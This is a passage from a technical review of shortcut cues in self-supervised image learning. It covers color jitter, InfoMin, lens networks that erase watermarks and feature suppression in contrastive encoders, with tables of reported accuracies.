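They express this in terms of mutual information, written *I*(**v**₁; **v**₂), which measures how much one view reveals about the other. The InfoNCE loss gives a lower bound on it. With *K* negatives and an average loss ℓ,

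$$I(\mathbf{v}_1;\mathbf{v}_2) \ge \log(K+1) - \ell$$

In the earlier example with three candidates, guessing gave a loss of 1.10 and the trained encoder a loss of 0.41. If 0.41 were the average over many anchors, the views would share at least 0.69 nats of information, or about one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. This lower bound measures how much information the views share but not whether that information concerns shapes or colors.

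For a downstream label **y** and an original image **x**, the best views are those that

$$\text{minimize } I(\mathbf{v}_1;\mathbf{v}_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\mathbf{v}_i;\mathbf{y}) = I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{y}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, 2$$

The condition requires each view to keep everything the image reveals about the label. Suppose the label has eight equally likely values, so identifying it takes three bits. If the views share ten bits, at least seven of those bits are irrelevant to the label. Ideally, the views share only the three bits that identify the label. If they share only two bits, they have lost information the task needs. The proof assumes that the encoder keeps all the information the views share and nothing more, which a real network only approximates.

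As the views share less, accuracy should therefore rise to a peak and then fall, tracing an upside-down U. Tian and colleagues found this shape in several experiments:

- **Distance between patches.** They used two 64-pixel patches from one photograph as views and varied the offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels in each direction. Downstream accuracy peaked at 128.
- **Color jitter.** They varied its strength from 0.125 to 2.5. Accuracy peaked at about 1.0, the value SimCLR uses.
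- **Crop size.** Accuracy was highest when crops covered at least 20% of the photograph. The usual minimum of 8% could cost more than a point.

Another experiment shows that the amount of shared information is not enough to choose views. One view was a blurred photograph and the other was the fine detail that the blur had removed. The estimated mutual information was highest at a blur setting of 0.7. Less blur lowered both this estimate and accuracy. More blur also lowered the estimate, but accuracy rose before it fell. Two pairs of views can therefore share the same amount of information and lead to different accuracy, because the information they share is different.

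An encoder can also learn one shared cue at the expense of another. In videos of digits moving across a photograph, the digit classification error was 16.8% when the views shared only the digit and 88.2% when they also shared the background. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90%. Tian and colleagues suggest that the encoder used the background as a shortcut.

The principle is hard to apply without knowing the downstream task. Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform an image's color channels so that two views made from the transformed channels shared as little information as possible. The table shows how well encoders trained on these views classified images from STL-10, a collection of small photographs. The columns give results for two ways of coding color, RGB and YDbDr, the second of which separates brightness from color.

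| How they made the views | RGB | YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 81.5% | 86.6% |
| Minimizing shared information, no labels | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Minimizing shared information, with 5,000 labels | 86.0% | 87.0% |

The method used labels to determine what to keep. Without them, it usually removed too much, and its results varied widely from run to run. Minderer and colleagues had raised the same difficulty with defining shortcuts by the target task.

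Tian and colleagues also chose a stronger set of augmentations by hand, including a jigsaw version of one view. After 800 epochs a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR after 1,000. Not all of that difference comes from the augmentations, because their method was built on MoCo, an improved version of which reached 71.1% after 800 epochs.

### What the projection head preserves

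An encoder that learns to ignore color may do badly on tasks that depend on it. SimCLR's projection head limits this problem. The loss applies only to the head's output, so the head can discard color information while the encoder below it keeps some of that information. In linear evaluation, the encoder's representation scored more than 10 points higher than the head's output.

The rotation test described earlier showed that information about rotation is lost in the head. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests for other changes by training small networks to detect them.

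| What the small network had to detect | Guessing | Encoder's representation | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Sobel filtering | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |
| Color or gray | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The head removed most traces of noise and filtering, but it was still easy to tell from its output whether a view was in color. The head may not have kept the actual colors, though, since a network can detect that a flower is not gray without being able to tell whether it is red or yellow.

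Even with a projection head, contrastive encoders have trouble telling similar species apart. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) pretrained SimCLR on a million photographs from iNat21, which covers 10,000 species of plants and animals. SimCLR scored 49.3% in linear evaluation, compared with 79.1% for a supervised network. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 64.4% against 74.1%.

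Other results suggest that lost color is an incomplete explanation. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a standard ResNet-50, SimCLR trailed the supervised encoder by 16.3 points on birds and 16.4 points on car models. Color helps little in identifying a car model. The supervised encoder had trained with the same color distortion, so the distortion alone cannot account for the gap. Cole and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss itself may favor coarse features.

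### Planckian jitter

*Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) tested the harm from color distortion more directly by replacing the default jitter, which can turn a yellow flower green, with a milder kind. The milder jitter changes the color of the light falling on the scene, as happens between a lamp-lit room and a cloudy day.

The method picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvins and uses Planck's law to calculate the light that an ideal heated body would emit at that temperature. It converts the light into three factors (ρ_R, ρ_G, ρ_B) and multiplies every pixel by them:

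$$(R', G', B') = (\rho_R R,\; \rho_G G,\; \rho_B B)$$

It then changes brightness and contrast. Multiplying the red, green and blue values by 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, for example, turns a white petal of (200, 200, 200) orange-brown (120, 90, 60) and changes a red petal from (200, 40, 40) to (120, 18, 12). Both petals look different under the new light but remain easy to tell apart.

Most of the experiments used SimSiam, a method that trains on positive pairs without negatives. Zini and colleagues first pretrained small networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 categories, and tested them on CIFAR-100 and on images of 102 kinds of flower.

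| Color augmentation | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Default jitter without gray views | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| Default jitter with gray views | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.31% | 42.75% |
| Default and Planckian encoders joined | 63.54% | 51.66% |

The default augmentation raised the score by 18 points on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 6.47 on flowers. Nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-100 depended on turning some views gray. Jitter without gray views did no better than leaving the colors alone. This may be because jitter changes all the colors in a view together, so an encoder can still match the relations between them, whereas a gray view has no hues to compare. No run used gray views without jitter, so gray views may work only when combined with jitter.

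The drawback was much less clear at higher resolution, when Zini and colleagues pretrained larger networks on ImageNet at 224 pixels and tested them on five other datasets.

| Encoder | Birds | Vegetables and fruit | Textures | Social events | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default jitter | 54.52% | 67.63% | 71.44% | 59.90% | 93.16% |
| Planckian jitter | 56.28% | 65.84% | 77.42% | 60.03% | 90.29% |
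| Two default encoders joined | 56.16% | 70.59% | 73.47% | 61.07% | 93.13% |
| Default and Planckian joined | 60.70% | 74.73% | 80.49% | 64.07% | 93.99% |

The default jitter now did better on flowers, even though Zini and colleagues had chosen that task because color matters there. They think shape and texture are so informative at this resolution that color adds little. To check, they shrank the flower photographs to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine texture. The default encoder fell from 91.90% to 49.23%, while the Planckian one fell only from 89.22% to 70.13%.

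They also turned the test photographs gray. The default encoder's accuracy on flowers fell only from 92.73% to 89.51%, but the Planckian encoder's fell from 88.97% to 21.38%. This supports the conjecture about histograms, since the encoder came to depend heavily on color when its training allowed it. The drop may exaggerate that dependence, because the Planckian encoder was trained on no gray views, whereas the default one was trained on many.

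Joining the two encoders gave the best results on all five collections. Joining two default encoders helped much less, so the longer representation explains only part of the improvement. The drawback is having to train two networks.

### One encoder with several projection heads

Xiao and colleagues wanted a single encoder that kept the information each augmentation would otherwise remove. They measured this loss of information with rotation, which an encoder must ignore for some tasks and detect for others. A linear classifier using the representation from an ordinary MoCo encoder identified which of four rotations had been applied to a photograph 61.1% of the time. After they added rotation to the encoder's augmentations, this fell to 43.3%, and accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

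Their remedy, leave-one-out contrastive learning, gives the encoder several projection heads. Suppose the augmentations are rotation and color distortion. For each query view, the program makes three more views of the same photograph:

1. One has a new rotation and new colors.
2. One has the query's rotation but new colors.
3. One has the query's colors but a new rotation.

The first head learns to match the query with the first view, so it ignores both changes. The second head must match the query with the view that has the same rotation and separate it from the other two views, even though they show the same photograph. It can do this only if the encoder has kept the orientation. The third head does the same for color. All three heads receive the same representation, so the encoder has to keep both orientation and color.

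This method made it possible to add rotation without the large loss of accuracy. It reached 65.2% accuracy at detecting rotation and 80.2% on the ImageNet categories. On a collection of 1,010 species, accuracy rose from 36.2% for ordinary MoCo to 46.1% for the best version, which joins features from all the heads and uses them instead of the encoder's representation.

Much of that ten-point gain came from other changes, because the best version had more augmentations and a larger representation than the baseline. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo the same three augmentations and the same number of heads, it scored 43.4% on species classification, compared with 45.9% for their method. Leaving one augmentation out of each head therefore added about 2.5 points.

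*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music. One head learns to ignore every change to a recording, and each of the other heads stays sensitive to one of those changes.

### Augmentations that sometimes destroy the label

InfoMin requires both views to preserve everything the downstream task needs. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that common practice does not follow this rule. Researchers routinely turn some views gray, although color helps to identify birds. If they wanted an encoder to ignore hue, they could convert every image to gray, but they avoid this because color is useful. An encoder that ignored every change in brightness would have to treat all images alike, because repeated brightening eventually turns any photograph white.

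An alternative explanation is that augmentation works like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot depend on any one of them. If color is missing from some pairs, the encoder has to learn other features for those pairs, but it can still learn color from the rest. On this account, SimCLR's mixture of gray and colored views is useful because it removes color only some of the time.

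To test the idea, Tamkin and colleagues used a viewmaker, a network that learns to alter images to make the contrastive task as hard as possible. A limit on the total change prevents it from erasing the whole picture. They trained encoders on small CIFAR-10 photographs with a shape, digit or letter drawn on top, and tested how well each encoder learned both the photograph and what was drawn on it.

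The viewmaker learned to obscure the added objects in many of the views, for example by drawing squares around shapes and adding strokes to digits. These changes often made the objects impossible to identify, but the encoders still learned to classify them well.

| Training images | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, SimCLR's augmentations | Added object, viewmaker | Added object, SimCLR's augmentations |
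|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 84.5% | 86.2% | – | – |
| With shapes | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| With letters | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

SimCLR's augmentations worked better than the viewmaker on plain photographs. The viewmaker did better when there were two things to learn, though not in every case. When those were photographs and letters, it gave better results for the letters but worse ones for the photographs.

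An audio test used recordings of spoken digits with background noise from a café, machinery or traffic. Augmentations that mask bands of time and frequency gave 97.0% accuracy on digits without background noise, but only 10.1%, the level of guessing, with it. The viewmaker scored 60.8% on the digits with noise. Masking did badly at identifying which of the three background noises was playing even when there was no speech (32.6%), so competition between features cannot explain all of its failures.

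Tamkin and colleagues also analyzed a simple linear model. It represents each feature by a number *s* in one view and *s*′ in the other, with

$$s' = \alpha s + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\xi$$

where ξ is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the feature survives augmentation. At α = 1 the two views agree exactly, and at α = 0 they are unrelated. In this model, learning one feature quickly can slow the learning of others, and adding noise to the easiest feature can speed them up. The added noise makes views less reliable for any task that needs the easy feature, but the encoder may end up with more features overall.

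Both accounts recommend distorting an easy cue such as color, but they differ on cues that are also useful. InfoMin assumes a single known task and would keep the cue intact if the task needs it. Tamkin and colleagues consider encoders meant for several tasks, where an intact cue can prevent the encoder from learning features that the other tasks need. Their images had artificial objects pasted on top, so the results may overstate how strongly features compete in ordinary photographs.

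### Color distortion in larger encoders

Larger training sets may make color distortion unnecessary. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Moutakanni and colleagues at Meta found that DINOv2, an image encoder, needed little beyond cropping when it trained on enough images. They also applied the same color changes to both views, which adds variety without teaching the encoder to ignore color. They concluded that augmentation had helped mainly by adding variety, as it does in supervised learning.

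SimCLR may still have needed color distortion. It trained on 1.3 million images and had to pick one photograph out of thousands, a task that color can largely solve. DINOv2 trains without negatives and also has to predict hidden patches of each image, for which a histogram of the whole picture is not enough.

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, is still trained to match crops of the same image and predict hidden patches. Its published training code also includes color jitter, grayscale conversion, blur and solarization, which inverts the brightest pixels. These augmentations take little compute, so including them does not show that an encoder of this size needs them.

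## Watermarks in rotation prediction and a network trained to erase shortcuts

Most of the defenses described so far began when someone suspected a particular cue. Minderer and colleagues instead trained a second network, which they call a lens, to find and weaken whatever makes a pretext task easy. One of their main examples was rotation prediction, in which text printed on a photograph can show which way is up.

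### Rotation prediction

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, introduced the task. The network receives each photograph in all four orientations and, for each copy, gives every possible rotation a probability. Write *r*ᵧ(*x*) for photograph *x* after rotation *y*, and *p*(*y* | ·) for the probability the network assigns to that rotation. The loss for one photograph is the average over its four copies:

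$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{y=1}^{4} \log p\big(y \mid r_y(x)\big)$$

A network that guesses at random among the four rotations has a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Gidaris and colleagues argued that to do better, it must recognize objects and learn how they usually appear in photographs. Their network scored 54.4 in object detection on Pascal VOC 2007, compared with 53.2 for jigsaw pretraining and 56.8 for pretraining on human labels.

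"Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations" uses quarter turns partly to avoid a shortcut. A program can make a quarter turn by only rearranging pixels, so it leaves none of the resizing traces that caused trouble in the counting task. Adding 45-degree turns, which require new pixel values, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.06% to 88.51%. The cause could be such traces, or that the eight angles are harder to tell apart. The paper concludes that rotation prediction needs no special preprocessing to keep the network from learning trivial features.

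That argument covers traces left by the program, but not cues already in the photograph, such as watermarks.

Parts of the subject can also reveal an image's rotation. In *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics*, Jenni, Jin and Favaro (2020) pretrained a network on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and then used linear classifiers to predict 40 facial attributes. With features from the last convolutional layer, the classifiers scored 62.1% after rotation prediction and 63.2% with random weights. Eyes and mouths nearly always have the same orientation in these pictures, so the network only has to detect one of them to predict the rotation. On the more varied photographs of STL-10, rotation prediction raised accuracy from 47.9% to 70.1%.

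### How the lens works

The lens takes in an image and produces a slightly altered version, which the encoder receives in place of the original. The two networks train at the same time with opposing aims. Write *g* for the lens, *F* for the encoder with its head, and ℓ for the pretext loss on one input *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ. The encoder minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = \sum_i \ell\big(F(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

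while the lens minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - g(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The second term is a reconstruction penalty, which grows with the squared difference between the original and altered pixels. Minderer and colleagues tried two versions of the first term. The "full" version is −𝓛_task, so the lens gains whenever the encoder does worse. The "least likely" version works only for classification tasks and replaces the true label with the answer the network considers least probable:

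$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_i \ell\big(F(g(x_i)),\, y_i^{\text{LL}}\big), \qquad y_i^{\text{LL}} = \arg\min_y \, p\big(y \mid g(x_i)\big)$$

If the network gives an upright photograph probabilities of 90% for upright, 6% for upside down, 3% for a left turn and 1% for a right turn, the full version lowers the 90% and the least-likely version raises the 1%.

A larger λ makes the lens change the image less. Suppose that hiding a watermark lowers the probability of the correct rotation from 97% to 40%. The pretext loss then rises from 0.03 to 0.92, a gain of 0.89 for the lens. The penalty is λ times the squared difference between the original and altered images. If that difference is 0.002, the penalty is 0.64 when λ is 320, which is less than the gain, so the lens hides the watermark. When λ is 2,560, the penalty is 5.12 and the lens leaves the watermark in place. In one photograph of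 a dog, the lens altered the eyes and nose even when λ was 2,560, but altered the legs only at lower values such as 320.

Minderer and colleagues join the representations of the altered and unaltered images because the dog's eyes could be useful in a later task. For three of their four pretext tasks, they also trained the encoder on both versions, but doing so for the fourth needed too much memory. They say that joining the representations ensures that removing shortcuts never reduces the information available. This claim is too strong, because training with the lens also affects how the encoder represents unaltered images.

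### Planted shortcuts on CIFAR-10

To check that a lens network could find a shortcut, Minderer and colleagues added either a small arrow or a shift between the color channels, like the fringes from a camera lens, to every CIFAR-10 image before rotating it. They then used a linear classifier to test how well the encoder had learned the dataset's ten kinds of object.

| Planted cue | Without the lens | With the lens |
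|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | – |
| Arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Color shift | 19.3% | 73.5% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so either cue alone almost stopped the encoder from learning about objects. The lens recovered most of the lost accuracy. These cues were in every image and always revealed the right answer, whereas watermarks appear in only some photographs. Natural shortcuts should therefore do less harm, and removing them should bring smaller gains.

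### Gains on four pretext tasks

The larger experiments used rotation, patch position, jigsaw puzzles and a task called Exemplar. Exemplar makes eight altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to represent the copies as more similar to one another than to other images, much as contrastive learning does. All four tasks kept their usual hand-made defenses against shortcuts.

Minderer and colleagues also compared the lens with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older technique that changes each pixel slightly to increase the loss. The table shows linear evaluation accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet.

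| Pretext task | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, lens | Places205, baseline | Places205, FGSM | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Exemplar | 43.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 41.2% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Patch position | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Jigsaw | 37.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 40.9% |

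The lens improved every score, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. On ImageNet, FGSM produced most of this gain for rotation and patch position, so part of the benefit may come from making inputs harder in any way. The lens had a clearer advantage on Places205 scenes, where FGSM lowered two scores.

For each task, the researchers tried five values of λ and reported the best result. They tuned FGSM the same way, but the baseline had no such setting, so the other two methods had a slight advantage over it. Choosing λ by downstream accuracy also requires labels, so the method is not fully automatic.

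The lens still helped by 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet when classifiers used only the altered images, so joining two representations does not explain the gains. The baseline also received two copies of its own representation in the joined comparison. With rotation on Places205, joining lowered accuracy from 41.8% for the altered images alone to 40.6%. Doubling the baseline's representation also lowered its accuracy, from 41.3% to 39.2%, so the larger classifier may have been harder to train.

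Minderer and colleagues also pretrained on one million frames from YouTube videos, which often contain credits, station logos and black bars. Rotation prediction worked less well on these frames than on ImageNet. The lens recovered about half of the lost accuracy on ImageNet classification. On Places205, the network trained on YouTube frames with the lens did about as well as the one trained on ImageNet without the lens.

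The two sources were compared by finding images that one lens altered much more than the other. The extra changes made by the lens trained on ImageNet were largest in photographs of dogs, which are unusually common in ImageNet. The lens trained on YouTube frames mainly altered strong horizontal and vertical edges, perhaps because of the black bars, and was also more sensitive to text.

### What the lens altered

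The alterations suggest which cues each pretext task rewards.

| Pretext task | What the lens mainly changed | Likely cue |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Heads and feet of animals, text and watermarks | Parts with a usual orientation |
| Exemplar | Color across the whole image | Average or dominant color |
| Patch position | Color fringes at sharp edges | Chromatic aberration |
| Jigsaw | Diffuse color toward the borders, and edges in brightness | Colors and lines that match across tiles |

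The Exemplar result supports Chen and colleagues' conjecture that encoders match views by color, especially since the task already turned two thirds of its copies gray. The jigsaw result fits Noroozi and Favaro's ablation, in which letting the network compare neighboring tiles did more harm than leaving the fringes in.

The lens could replace some hand-made augmentations. In the tasks that normally turn some images gray, it compensated for omitting that step, and Exemplar even did better without it. For patch position, it could partly replace random shifts of the patches. It could not replace the step that standardizes the colors of each patch. Minderer and colleagues attribute this failure to the reconstruction penalty, which is large for changes that affect a whole image. Shifting every pixel value by 0.1 gives an average squared difference of 0.01, four times as much as changing 1% of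 the values by 0.5.

### Mixed results with SimCLR

SimCLR already had a carefully tuned set of augmentations, and in an informal trial the lens did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy under linear evaluation was 68.9% without the lens and lower at every λ tested, with the smallest drop when the lens altered images least. The lens mostly dulled colors and blurred fine detail, much as SimCLR's own color distortion and blur do. When Minderer and colleagues removed those two augmentations, the lens improved accuracy, but not beyond that of SimCLR with its original augmentations.

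The lens made the encoder rely more on shape. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, SimCLR's decisions matched the shape 28.86% of the time without the lens and over 40% of the time with it.

The researchers then fine-tuned both encoders on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks.

| Tasks | SimCLR | SimCLR with the lens |
|---|---|---|
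| Natural photographs | 51.08 | 49.96 |
| Specialized images, such as medical scans | 74.74 | 76.89 |
| Structured tasks, such as counting objects | 33.82 | 40.17 |
| Average of all 19 | 48.79 | 51.51 |

Nearly all of the net gain came from the structured tasks, while the score on natural photographs fell. Color and fine texture may therefore be shortcuts for counting objects but useful for classifying photographs, which Noroozi and Favaro's definition allows.

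### The risk of erasing useful content

A network trained to make a task harder has no information about which cues will matter later. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that the lens method assumes the reconstruction penalty protects important features. But the penalty measures how much the pixels change, not how important they are. A dog's eyes cover few pixels, so altering them can increase the penalty as little as hiding a small watermark does.

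Tian and colleagues' experiments with a network trained to transform color channels show that the risk is real, since the network usually removed too much when it had no labels. A version trained only to preserve information about the labels scored 79.9% and 78.5% for the two ways of coding color, below both the version without labels and the one that combined the two aims. Making the views share less therefore helped, but it helped most when labels limited what the network could remove. These networks had no reconstruction penalty, so they may have been more prone to removing too much than the lens.

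Tamkin and colleagues argue in *Feature Dropout* that erasing a useful cue may also do little harm if it happens only some of the time. They altered images 1,200 times with their viewmaker network and measured how well a classifier could still recognize the added object. The results formed two clusters, and the object remained recognizable in only one of them. Training on both lens-altered and unaltered images should have a similar effect, since any cue the lens erases is still present in the unaltered version.

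### Repairing damaged images

Two years before the lens, Jenni and Favaro (2018), in *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts*, trained a network to hide shortcuts in one pretext task, telling real photographs from damaged ones. To damage a photograph, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a grid of features and redraws it. They deleted about half the grid's entries at random, each covering a patch 18 pixels wide.

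Redrawing the damaged grid directly would leave obvious flaws in texture, so a repair network filled the gaps. It was trained against the network that had to spot the damage. A mask confined the repairs to the deleted parts, so the resulting image could have convincing fur in every small area without showing a recognizable dog.

The redrawing also leaves faint traces, which would let a network distinguish damaged images from untouched photographs. Jenni and Favaro removed this cue by passing the real photographs through the autoencoder too. The table shows classification accuracy on STL-10 after pretraining.

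| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half the grid deleted, with all defenses | 79.94% |
| Untouched photographs as the real images | 74.99% |
| No repair network | 54.74% |
| Only 10% of the grid deleted | 70.92% |
| 70% of the grid deleted | 81.06% |

Processing both kinds of image the same way added about five points, and the repair network added 25. The repair network hides flaws that the pretext task creates, whereas the lens weakens cues already in the photograph and can work with other tasks.

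Jenni and colleagues used a similar defense in 2020. One of their tasks was to detect a patch whose center a network had filled in from only a thin border. To hide the traces of that network, they also redrew patches in half of the unaltered images. Without this step, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 76.2% to 69.5%. On faces, combining this task with warping and rotation gave 69.2%, and leaving out rotation lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

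### Removing cues gradually

Hand-made defenses can also destroy useful information, such as the part of an object that a crop cuts off. Keshav and Delattre (2020), in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, tried to limit this loss by starting with easy puzzles and making them harder. The network trained on four-tile jigsaws made from STL-10 images, first with whole tiles and then with random crops that shrank in small steps to 80% of each tile.

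They report better classification afterward than with fixed crop sizes. The study was small and used a single dataset. Normalizing each tile made no difference in their experiments, although removing normalization did the most harm in Noroozi and Favaro's. It is therefore unclear whether the benefit would carry over to the original nine-tile task.

### Learned augmentations up to 2026

*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes rotation prediction and jigsaw puzzles as early methods and says that image encoders now mostly learn by matching augmented views. Attempts to remove shortcuts automatically have therefore moved to generating those views.

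*Viewmaker Networks* (Tamkin, Wu and Goodman, 2020) introduced the viewmaker that the *Feature Dropout* experiments later used. It resembles the lens but has a fixed limit on changes instead of the lens's penalty, and a random input lets it produce different views of the same image. On CIFAR-10, the viewmaker gave 84.5% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for random noise with the same limit.

Adding the viewmaker to cropping and flipping raised accuracy from 73.2% to 83.1%, but adding it to SimCLR's full set of augmentations brought no gain. The lens had shown the same pattern. Learned changes were more useful for speech, where hand-made augmentations were less developed. Accuracy on spoken digits reached 93.3%, compared with 63.9% for the better of two hand-made sets. But accuracy at identifying speakers in the LibriSpeech recordings fell from 97.1% to 88.3%, so the viewmaker may have obscured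 differences between voices.

*Constructive Assimilation* (2023) reports that adding generated views to hand-made ones improved results on three datasets, but that the gain depended heavily on how training combined the two.

*Learning What to Predict* (2026) uses labels to guide how its augmentation module alters the views for DINO, a method that matches views without negatives. A small set of labeled examples shows how the encoder would need to change to outline objects and estimate depth better. The module then learns to produce views that push the encoder in a similar direction, and penalties keep the views from becoming arbitrary corruptions. The labels never train the encoder directly, but the method needs to know some downstream tasks in advance.

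Another approach is to randomize a cue instead of erasing it. Two views of a noisy photograph can share the same noise, which the encoder could use to match them. *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning Via Noise-Aligned View Generation* (2026) estimates the clean image with an existing denoising network, then adds fresh noise of the original kind to each view. The views still look noisy, but the encoder can no longer use the noise to match them.

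More flexible training methods can bring back a shortcut that augmentation had removed. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) gives the model an extra variable that describes how two views differ. If that variable can record any difference, including a random change in color, the encoder can again rely on low-level image statistics. To prevent this, the method computes the variable from a separately augmented version of the second view.

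Many researchers still design augmentations by hand for each kind of image. Moummad and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, found that the standard augmentations worked poorly for plant species, while self-supervised training with a set designed for plants nearly matched training with labels. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) added augmentations one at a time. Most of the improvement came from the first few, and the best combination depended on how the researchers evaluated the encoder.

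## Experiments in which an easy feature suppresses a harder one

Minderer and colleagues showed with planted arrows and color shifts that a cue can do great harm, but not how strong it has to be. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built three datasets in which they could strengthen a planted cue step by step. Ting Chen had also led the work on SimCLR, where he and his colleagues only conjectured that color histograms were to blame for poor features.

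Each dataset contains competing features, meaning that either is enough, or nearly enough, to match two views of an image. Feature suppression occurs when a model fails to learn one of them because the other already solves the task.

### Handwritten digits over photographs

In one dataset, every ImageNet photograph has copies of a single handwritten digit in nine fixed places. The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples. They are added before SimCLR's usual cropping and color distortion, so even a small crop is likely to show part of a copy.

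Chen, Luo and Li varied the number of different digit images from none to all 60,000, counting sevens written by two people as two images. With eight digit images and a batch of 1,024 photographs, about 128 other photographs share any given image, so it narrows the choice of partner but doesn't identify it. With 60,000, usually no other photograph in the batch has the same digit image, and the encoder can find the partner from the handwriting alone.

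As the number of digit images grew, linear evaluation accuracy rose for digits and fell steeply for ImageNet objects. This happened at all three temperatures tested, and changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference.

A supervised network trained on the same pictures with object labels did about equally well however many digits there were, so the digits had not hidden the objects. Because the digits were unrelated to the object labels, they could not help the network predict them, so this control does not show that supervised learning resists suppression. Chen, Luo and Li mention earlier work suggesting that features can also suppress one another in supervised training.

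### A large digit beside a small one

The second dataset places two MNIST digits at random on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. After pretraining, a linear classifier has to recognize a single digit of one of these sizes. The table shows accuracy on the small digit, except in the last row.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
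|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 97.6% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.7% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Large digit, SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

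At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's representation retains information about the small digit when the other digit has four times its area. When the other digit has nine times its area, the representation contains little more information about the small digit than an untrained network's does. The supervised results show that the small digit is equally legible throughout.

Crowding does not explain the failure either. In a related test with digits of equal size, SimCLR still reached 98.9% with eight digits on the canvas and 96.4% with 16. Cropping may contribute, because a random crop can miss a 20-pixel digit entirely but will usually include part of an 80-pixel one. The larger digit, besides being easier to see, is therefore more likely to appear in both views.

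### Random bits in extra channels

The third dataset, RandBit, adds channels to an image's red, green and blue ones, which it leaves unchanged. Each image gets a random number, written in binary with one bit per channel, and every pixel in a channel holds the same value. With four bits, the number 11 becomes 1011, so the image gains one channel of ones, one of zeros and two more of ones. Augmentation changes only the original color channels, so both views carry the same number.

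On MNIST, linear evaluation accuracy dropped quickly after a few bits were added. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely, and results on ImageNet were similar. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and MoCo's queue of negatives did not prevent the damage. Lower temperatures reduced it slightly but gave worse results when no bits were added. In preliminary tests, BYOL, a method that trains without negatives, had the same problem.

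Later researchers have reused the design. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) adds random bits to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) combines MNIST digits with STL-10 objects. Tamkin and colleagues drew digits on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the digits had a similar effect on SimCLR.

### How a short code uses up the loss

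Chen, Luo and Li attribute the damage to saturation, the point at which learning further features barely lowers the contrastive loss. In an idealized example, the loss reaches this point early.

Suppose the encoder must find one positive among 1,023 negatives, and every image carries a random *k*-bit code that both of its views share. Suppose also that the encoder represents only the code, and gives images with different codes such low similarity that they add nothing to the loss. On average, 1,023/2ᵏ of the negatives have the same code as the anchor. The encoder cannot tell these from the positive, so it divides the probability equally among them, and the remaining loss is roughly

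$$\ell \approx \log\left(1 + \frac{1023}{2^{k}}\right)$$

| Bits in the code | Negatives with the same code | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 63.9 | 4.17 |
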